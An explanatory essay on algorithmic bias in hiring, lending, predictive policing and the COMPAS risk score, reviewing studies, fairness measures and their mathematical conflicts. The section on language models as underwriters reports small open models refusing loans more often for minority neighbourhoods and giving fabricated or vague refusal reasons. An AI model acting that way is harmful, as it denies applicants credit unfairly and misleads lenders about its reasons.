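A classifier can predict accurately and still treat groups differently. Evolv, which helped employers reduce staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can also indicate race. Evolv stopped using it, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies did not. Employers want people who stay, and a long commute is a plausible reason to leave, so distance is more relevant than the first letter of a surname would be. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious point at which a fact becomes too closely tied to race to use, or relevant enough to use anyway. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about programming jobs, where the age at which someone began to program correlates with sex but experience is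 also relevant to the work.

Dropping one proxy often achieves little, because many weak proxies can together predict a person's group. Suppose a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone visits a certain website, is true of 55% of women and 45% of men. A guess at someone's sex based on that fact is right 55% of the time. With 100 such facts, unrelated to one another within each sex, the guess is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. Facebook removed gender, age, postcode and several other facts from the algorithm behind a tool that finds new audiences for advertisers. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) conclude in their lecture slides on the case that the outcome did not change very much.

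An employer could also deliberately look for proxies to hide its prejudice. The bank above could have chosen its district rule for this reason, and its decisions would have been the same. Barocas and Selbst considered such masking possible but less pressing than accidental discrimination. Most job discrimination is already hard to prove, they argued, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it. This argument weakens as the software gets cheaper.

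### Predictions that produce their own data

Unlike the mechanisms so far, which can operate in a model that a company trains once, feedback takes time. Lum and Isaac (2016) studied it in *To predict and serve?*, using an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral.

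Lum and Isaac asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a predictive policing algorithm against drug crime. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When they ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011, it would have sent officers to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs about equally. They concluded that the algorithm was predicting future policing rather than future crime.

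Some readers objected that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the algorithm's input had been a version of the police department's crime reports. A better objection is that national survey rates may not fit Oakland and that some people lie about their drug use, though they have less reason to lie in a health survey than to the police.

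The twofold difference comes from the records, just as the bank's gap came from its officers. It isn't the result of feedback, which Lum and Isaac studied in a separate simulation. There, officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes were added to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise, but not how strong a real one would be.

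*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. In its model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in, but he can't find crimes in the area he didn't visit.

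If 10% of visits to the red area and 11% of visits to the black area turn up a crime, the share of black balls eventually approaches 100%. Nearly all patrols then go to an area with barely more crime, which is the extreme case of Harcourt's ratchet. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the mix settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws, so, as in Harcourt's model, equal crime rates do not correct uneven patrols.

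Real police forces also receive reports from residents, which come in regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. When the simulation used only incidents that officers discovered, that share rose to 100%. When residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula gives about 60%, which is still too high but far from 100%.

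The loop disappears altogether if the model uses only residents' reports, or if the police discount their own discoveries according to how much they patrol each area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police would randomly discard 90% of the incidents that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. In simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, whereas Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends on how much people trust the police. If one area's residents rarely call them, a model that uses only calls will underestimate crime there even without a loop.

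A prediction can also directly change the outcome it predicts, without any retraining. American courts assign defendants to bail judges roughly at random, and some judges are stricter than others, so researchers can compare similar people who were and weren't detained before trial. According to Barocas and colleagues, such studies found that detention itself makes a conviction more likely. If a score led judges to detain people, it would therefore look more accurate than it was when checked against convictions.

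The feedback loop in lending is simpler. The bank in the two-district example now lends to nobody in X, so it will never discover that people there repay. If it retrains the model on its own decisions, the new model will score X at 0 and everywhere else at 1, and group B's approval rate will stay at 20% every year. This kind of feedback preserves a gap without widening it, so it would not explain the steadily falling approval rate in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario.

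## Did the predicted mortgage discrimination appear?

In 2023, American mortgage lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The lending algorithm in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's thought experiment would produce a gap like this, but so would a program that judged everyone's risk correctly in a country where Black families have less money on average.

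Their scenario involves more than the gap, because the program effectively recovers race from addresses without ever being given it, and Black applicants' approval rate keeps falling. Programs that never receive race do give unequal results, but researchers have found little evidence that conventional credit models do so by inferring race, and no evidence of a steadily falling approval rate. The evidence on loan prices and on newer kinds of model is less reassuring.

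### Do credit scores stand in for race?

The most direct test is the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The Board's staff had the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, and the Social Security Administration supplied their race and sex. Eighteen months after the first records, the staff checked who had fallen seriously behind on a debt. They then built their own scoring model as the industry does, using 19 facts about people's credit accounts.

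The Board considers a fact about a borrower a proxy for race if it predicts repayment partly because it indicates race. Suppose that having a finance-company loan does not affect whether someone repays, but that Black borrowers have more of these loans and also default more because they have less in savings. A model trained on everyone would deduct points for finance-company loans, but a model trained only on white borrowers would not, because among them the loans do not predict repayment.

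The staff therefore kept the 19 facts and recalculated their weights in two ways. First they used data only from non-Hispanic white people. Then they used data from everyone and added race as a variable, to absorb any average difference in repayment between the groups. They ignored that variable when they computed the scores. If the original weights had depended on race, both new models should have predicted less well, and Black people's scores should have gone up.

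The new models predicted about equally well, and Black people's mean score rose by only 0.1 point on a 100-point ranking scale, on which they stood 28.3 points below white people. Critics had raised concerns about finance-company loans, but these loans had virtually the same weight in all three models. The staff found little evidence of a proxy effect for sex, but they did find a small one for age. People aged 62 or older scored about 1.5 points lower than in an age-neutral model.

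This is good evidence against the scenario's mechanism in ordinary credit scores. It doesn't explain the 28-point gap, which may come from differences in wealth and employment that the staff could not observe. It also doesn't test the effect of addresses, because none of the 19 facts was an address. On average, Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not exaggerate their risk.

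Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, object that the Board's definition of a proxy is hard to apply to complex models, which can combine many weak proxies. They cite Talia Gillis's finding that the facts in public mortgage records together predict race better than a zip code does. The Board compared complete scores as well as single facts, so its result covers combinations within its own simple model, but not within a model that can combine hundreds of facts in any way.

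### Replacing the old statistics with machine learning

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if lenders switched from logistic regression to machine learning. Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each fact a fixed weight. The machine learning methods included random forests, which average many decision trees. The models lenders would use did not include race as an input. In a VoxEU article about an earlier version of the study, which used about 10 million mortgages from 2009–2013, they reported that a random forest lowered the predicted risk of about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

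The forest might have been inferring race from the other facts, which the researchers call triangulation. It might also have been finding real patterns in risk that fixed weights miss. Suppose that out of 100 borrowers, 70 have neither a low income nor a small deposit, 10 have only a low income, 10 have only a small deposit, and 10 have both. Their default rates are 2%, 4%, 4% and 12%, regardless of group. A least-squares model with one fixed weight for each weakness can't represent the extra risk of having both, so it predicts 5.9% for people with one weakness and 10.1% for people with both. A more flexible model predicts the correct 4% and 12%. If group B has more borrowers with both weaknesses than with only one, its average predicted risk is higher under the flexible model, even though that model has learned nothing about groups.

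To separate the two explanations, the researchers first added race to the logistic model and then, keeping race, replaced that model with the random forest. If the forest's advantage came mainly from inferring race, the first step should have produced most of the improvement in accuracy, but it produced less than 10%. Reversing the order of the steps changes the numbers, but flexibility still matters more.

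That finding concerns accuracy, and a borrower whose rate goes up may not care which explanation is right. The researchers also simulated how lenders would use the predictions. In the simulation, machine learning made interest rates more unequal between groups but helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, so approvals moved in the opposite direction from those in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario.

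### Prices at online lenders

Differences in interest rates are usually hard to interpret because a lender can say that one borrower was riskier. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored companies buy many American mortgages, guarantee them against default and charge lenders for the guarantee on a set scale. If two borrowers fall in the same place on that scale, the lender has no reason based on default risk to charge them different rates.

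Lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk. The difference came to over $450 million a year and was larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. An earlier working paper of the same title (Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) put the gap at 0.079 percentage points for loans to buy a home, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage.

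Online lenders, which take applications without a face-to-face meeting, had about the same gap on loans that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gap was smaller on some government-insured loans, so removing the loan officer did not reliably remove the disparity. The researchers suggested that lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around. Like the imaginary bank's software, software that set prices this way could use a borrower's address, but to predict what price she would accept instead of whether she would repay.

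The working paper estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. It found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals, unlike in their pricing, and found that discrimination was declining overall. These estimates deserve some caution, because the same paper's figures of $765 million a year in extra interest and 40% less price discrimination by online lenders both look weaker in the published results.

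### An analysis, an accusation and a settlement

The best-known claim that mortgage software discriminates in approvals comes from the news organization The Markup. In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner analysed more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019. They found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants, and 40% more likely to refuse Latino applicants, than white applicants who were similar on 17 factors, including income and debts.

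Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, and The Markup replied that the government removes them from the public records. Both were right, and the omission matters a lot because average scores differ widely between racial groups. Three Federal Reserve economists, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, later used confidential records that include the scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), they concluded that differences in risk explained all but one or two percentage points of the gap in denials. The Markup's data recorded only each lender's final decision, so they could not show whether software or a person had caused a refusal.

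An accusation of sex discrimination held up less well. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one of them only has a card on the other's account. The department did criticize the card's customer service and its lack of transparency, since applicants who got a puzzling result and no explanation couldn't tell that the cause was innocent.

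The case of the student lender Earnest came closer to the scenario. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts. According to her office, the company's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Like an address, a college's default rate describes the people around an applicant, not her own payment history. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. But investigators identified the input they objected to and held the company responsible, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had feared that the cause would be nearly impossible to find and that nobody would take the blame.

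### Language models as underwriters

Large language models are much harder to inspect than Earnest's model. In early experiments, researchers included the applicant's race and found that it affected the models' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues withheld race and changed the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and matched each neighbourhood with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. They then gave four small open models each application with the original neighbourhood and with the matched one, keeping the applicant's income, debts and loan the same.

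Three of the four models refused the same applications significantly more often when they came from minority areas than from white areas. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same people applied from white areas.

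The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had a gap of only 0.6 points, but its reasons for refusal differed by area. When it refused both versions of an application, one from a Hispanic area in New York and one from a white area, it listed "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the Hispanic area and 7.7% for the white one. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason given only as "Other". The finance model cited credit history more often in minority areas, though the prompt contained no credit history. Some of the reasons a lender got from these models would therefore have been made up.

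Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap, to 5.6 points, but slightly increased Qwen's. Telling them to act as fair-lending examiners increased the gap for both Llama models.

These results support the prediction that withholding race isn't enough, but they are a weaker test of it than they may seem. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, so the models, unlike the program in the scenario, didn't have to work out who lived there. The prompts also lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Lenders are more likely to use larger commercial models, which the researchers did not test, and to have a person review the decision. The researchers also used a prompt format different from the one most of the models had trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions.

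### Thin files and missing data

A credit score can disadvantage a group without being too low on average if it contains less information about that group's members. Suppose that 80% of the applicants in each of two groups would repay, and that a lender approves only applicants with at least an 85% chance of repaying. The first group has long credit records, so the lender can tell almost perfectly who will repay, and it approves about 80% of the group. In the second group, the records are nearly empty, so everyone gets a score of 80%. That score is correct on average, but the lender rejects the whole group because 80% is below its cutoff.

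Economists found a milder form of this in the US mortgage market. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Adding race to the model would help little, but the economists estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. The Federal Reserve Board had found a related problem among recent immigrants, who repaid better than their scores predicted. Their American credit histories were as short as young people's, but they repaid like others of their own age. Some of the clearest evidence for the predicted unequal accuracy comes from lending.

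Outside mortgages, researchers often can't make such comparisons because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race when someone applies for a credit card or a personal loan. Lenders may collect the information voluntarily to test themselves, but Kumar and colleagues report that very few do, perhaps because they fear what they would find. Regulators have sometimes had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, which is the same kind of inference that critics worry lenders' software will make.

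Even complete records of race and credit scores would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. A lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

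## Were criminal risk scores biased, and by which measure?

Criminal courts find out more about their mistakes than lenders do, because they release many defendants a program scored as risky, and later records show which of them were arrested again. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, used such records to argue that a widely used American risk score was biased against Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. Both had correct figures but used different measures of fairness, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score can't satisfy both measures when police rearrest one group more often than the other.

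### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), which keeps the formula secret. It dates from 1998 and had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

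The program turns the answers into separate scores for general recidivism (committing another crime), violent recidivism and failing to appear in court. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The general score is supposed to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica did its study, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Elsewhere, parole boards and sentencing judges also consult such scores. On 13 July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against defendant Eric Loomis and allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, as The Century Foundation reports.

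### What ProPublica counted

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records running to April 2016. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They checked 400 of the matches and found that just under 4% were wrong.

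To calculate error rates, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| Score and outcome after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low score, new arrest (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
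| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants.

ProPublica illustrated the finding with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who had four juvenile misdemeanors on her record, scored 8 and did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, who had committed two armed robberies, scored 3 and later committed grand theft. The two cases prove little by themselves, because the full data contain more than 1,200 errors of each kind and a reporter could find almost any contrast among them.

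The data also had a flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This mistake raised the apparent recidivism rate from about 36% to 45%. It hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does affect any figure that combines the two outcomes.

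### The developer's reply

Northpointe pointed to a different comparison in the same data. Of the people with medium or high scores, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company maintains that its scales are equally accurate for both groups. It also dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", a phrase ProPublica quoted when it stood by its findings. The objection has some merit, because a false positive rate is calculated only among people who do not reoffend, and a judge doesn't know whether a defendant will be one of them. The judge knows only the defendant's score, and needs to know how likely people with that score are to reoffend.

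Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS against the charge of bias but said they were not endorsing it. Their reanalysis of ProPublica's data, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. About 70% of the time in each group, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than one who was not.

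They were right that ProPublica's reporters had read too much into one result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That complaint is fair, but it applies more to Broward County, which was using the scales before trial, than to the reporters who checked the results.

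Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but the racial disparity remained when they counted only high scores as predictions of recidivism. The false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but raised the ratio from just under two to nearly three.

By Northpointe's own measure, the scores did worse on sex than on race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. A judge who took "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone would therefore have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a version of the test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The remedy here is for the program to take sex into account rather than ignore it.

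### Four measures and an identity

The argument over COMPAS involves four measures of fairness. The figures for the first three come from ProPublica's table, and those for the fourth, calibration, come from Flores and colleagues' slightly smaller sample.

| Measure | What must be equal between groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
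| Equal error rates | False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| | False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | Share rearrested among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | Share rearrested at each score (here low, medium, high) | 35%, 56%, 75% | 29%, 53%, 73% |

A score can be calibrated without having predictive parity. Suppose a score of 8 means a 65% risk and a 10 means an 85% risk in both groups. If most of one group's high scores are 10s and most of the other's are 8s, the people labeled "high risk" will have a higher average risk in the first group, even though each score means the same in both.

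Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* how predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates. A group's base rate, *p*, is here the share of its members whom police rearrest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of *N* people, police rearrest *pN*, and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

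FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ.

A score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups will have different false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. In a group of 100 people with a base rate of 50%, it correctly flags 30 of the 50 who reoffend. Those 30 must be 60% of all flags, so it also wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group of 100 with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 18 of the 30 who reoffend and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who don't, a false positive rate of about 17%.

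The base rates in Chouldechova's Broward sample were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Its developers could still have chosen among these. In the invented example, they could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% without changing the PPV, but its false negative rate would rise from 40% to 74%. Chouldechova calculated that doing the same for Black defendants in Broward would mean missing around 70% of those who reoffend. Developers could instead let the PPV differ between the groups, for example by setting a different threshold for each. She found that allowing even a small difference in PPV gives developers much more freedom to balance the error rates, and thought this might be the best choice in some cases.

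The identity doesn't rule out bias as a cause of part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining difference might come from other answers on the questionnaire, such as those about friends and family, but her analysis couldn't show which.

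### A theorem about scores without thresholds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains even if judges are given the score itself, with no line drawn between "low" and "high". They considered three requirements. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who get a score of 0.3 reoffend. The people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must the people who don't.

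The core of the argument is short. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. That average is also a mixture of the average score *a* among those who reoffend and the average score *b* among those who don't:

*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The other two conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. But for given values of *a* and *b*, the equation normally has only one solution for *p*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, then *p* has to be 3/7, or about 43%, and a group with any other base rate breaks one of the conditions. The equation holds for every *p* only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, meaning the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

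A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of these two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

### Testing experts had the same argument

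Psychologists had faced this problem more than 40 years earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether aptitude tests discriminated against Black students and job applicants, and researchers tried to define a fair test mathematically. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that between 1966 and 1976 those researchers devised many of the fairness measures computer scientists now use.

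T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if a single line relating test scores to later results gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for some group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary's criterion is closely related to calibration, and the professional standards that Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of ignoring belong to the same tradition.

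Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's criterion and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. COMPAS fails a version of this standard. In ProPublica's table, it flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 whom police rearrested, but 88 white defendants for every 100 rearrested.

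That same year Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same exceptions in 2016. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which means equal false negative rates. Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year but did not recommend it.

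Interest in defining test fairness peaked in March 1976, when a journal of educational measurement devoted an issue to the subject, and then research on these definitions mostly stopped. Linn had pointed out that each formula for fairness contains a value judgement, and more mathematics could not settle which values were right. In 2001, Cole wrote that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test is fair.

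The US government tried one possible compromise. From 1981, its Employment Service ranked job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, which had much the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Proposals today to equalize error rates with race-specific thresholds are similar, although the ban applied to employment tests, not courts.

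### Which measure should govern?

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their colleagues make the best-known case against equalizing error rates. They argue that a court should hold everyone to one standard by detaining people above the same level of risk, whatever their race. If the risk estimates are accurate, this also prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions.

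In an invented example, everyone has either a 70% or a 20% risk, and the court detains those at 70%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 70% risk (detained) | 60 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk (released) | 40 | 80 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Detained but would not have reoffended | 18 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 18/50 = 36% | 6/70 = 9% |

The court has treated people with the same risk identically, yet group A's false positive rate is four times group B's. To lower A's rate to B's, it would have to release about 46 of A's 60 high-risk members, and about 32 of those would reoffend. Or it could raise B's rate to A's by detaining 24 of B's low-risk members while releasing people in A with the same risk. Neither change seems clearly fairer.

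But a defender of equal error rates can point to the people in the same table who would not have reoffended. Such a person in group A has a 36% chance of being jailed needlessly, rather than 9%, only because more people in his group have a high-risk profile. Chouldechova illustrates this by applying simple sentencing rules to the Broward data. Under those rules, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants at nearly every level of offence, both among people who reoffended and among people who didn't.

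How much this matters depends on what a high score leads to. The federal courts use a different tool partly to decide which offenders need the most help to stay out of trouble. When a high score leads to drug treatment or job training, a false positive harms the person much less than a night in jail would, and a false negative may be the worse mistake.

The argument for a single threshold also depends on good risk estimates. A score can be calibrated yet contain little information about one group, as with borrowers who have thin credit files. More seriously, every number so far is based on arrests. Police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, so many people with "no new arrest" may have committed a new crime.

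Suppose that 40% of each group reoffends, but police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will put the first group's average risk at 1.5 times the second's, although both groups reoffend at the same rate, and checking the score against more arrest data won't reveal the error. Lum and Isaac's work on drug arrests in Oakland is a reason to take this seriously. The problem affects ProPublica's error rates as much as Northpointe's reply, because someone who reoffends without getting caught counts as a correct prediction if their score was low and as a false positive if it was medium or high.

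The legal scholar Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that if the past differs by race, any method of predicting the future from it will carry the difference forward, whether a program or a judge makes the prediction. Choosing a better fairness measure therefore can't remove the problem. In her view, a risk that courts can't measure without racial distortion doesn't justify coercion. Where courts can assess risk reliably, she thinks they should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

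### Two facts and a crowd

Perfect prediction would remove the conflict, so it matters how accurate COMPAS is. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with people recruited online who had no known expertise in criminal justice. The participants read short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Individually, they were right about 62% of the time. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

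Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 inputs. The participants' judgements differed by race, as the software's did, even though the descriptions didn't mention race.

The result also had legal implications, because American courts can exclude expert testimony that tells jurors nothing they couldn't work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have used the study to argue against risk scores.

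Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment had made the task too easy. The descriptions contained almost nothing but facts that predict recidivism, which a judge has to pick out of a thick file. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. They added that the software had beaten the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin.

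Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. When they repeated the original conditions, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked people to predict violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

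A program that predicted "no violent crime" for everybody would have matched the 89%, so a better test is whether a method can pick out the riskiest people. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions and no feedback for another set of records, in which 9% of people returned to prison. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

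Dressel and Farid were right that a two-line formula could do nearly everything COMPAS did in Broward, but their experiment doesn't show that courts would predict as well without any formula. COMPAS was about 65% accurate, far short of the perfect prediction that would resolve the argument about fairness.

### Whether a score still means what it did

According to *Algorithmic fairness*, judges and parole boards have increasingly relied on recidivism scores over the last decade, and Lin and colleagues note that a federal prison reform law depends on risk assessment. Individual tools have often had little evidence behind them. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of them in 2013 and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies in the United States, often conducted by the tool's developers.

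Validation can also go out of date. The Broward figures cover people who went through one county's jail in 2013 and 2014. If the police change whom they arrest, or the county changes whom it releases, a score of 8 may indicate a different risk. A court that uses COMPAS in 2026 would need recent outcomes for its own defendants, broken down by race and sex, to know what risk a score indicates.

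## Does face recognition still make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities?

Some of the widest published gaps between groups in face recognition accuracy have shrunk a great deal since 2018, but the software that British police use to look for suspects still makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The size of these gaps depends heavily on a threshold that the police choose. Face recognition offers a cleaner test of the prediction that accuracy would be unequal than crime or loan decisions do, because a laboratory that photographs volunteers knows exactly who they are. A court can't be certain that a defendant with no new arrest stayed out of crime, and the "right" answer about a borrower may rest on a loan officer's opinion.

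### Guessing sex, comparing faces and searching a database

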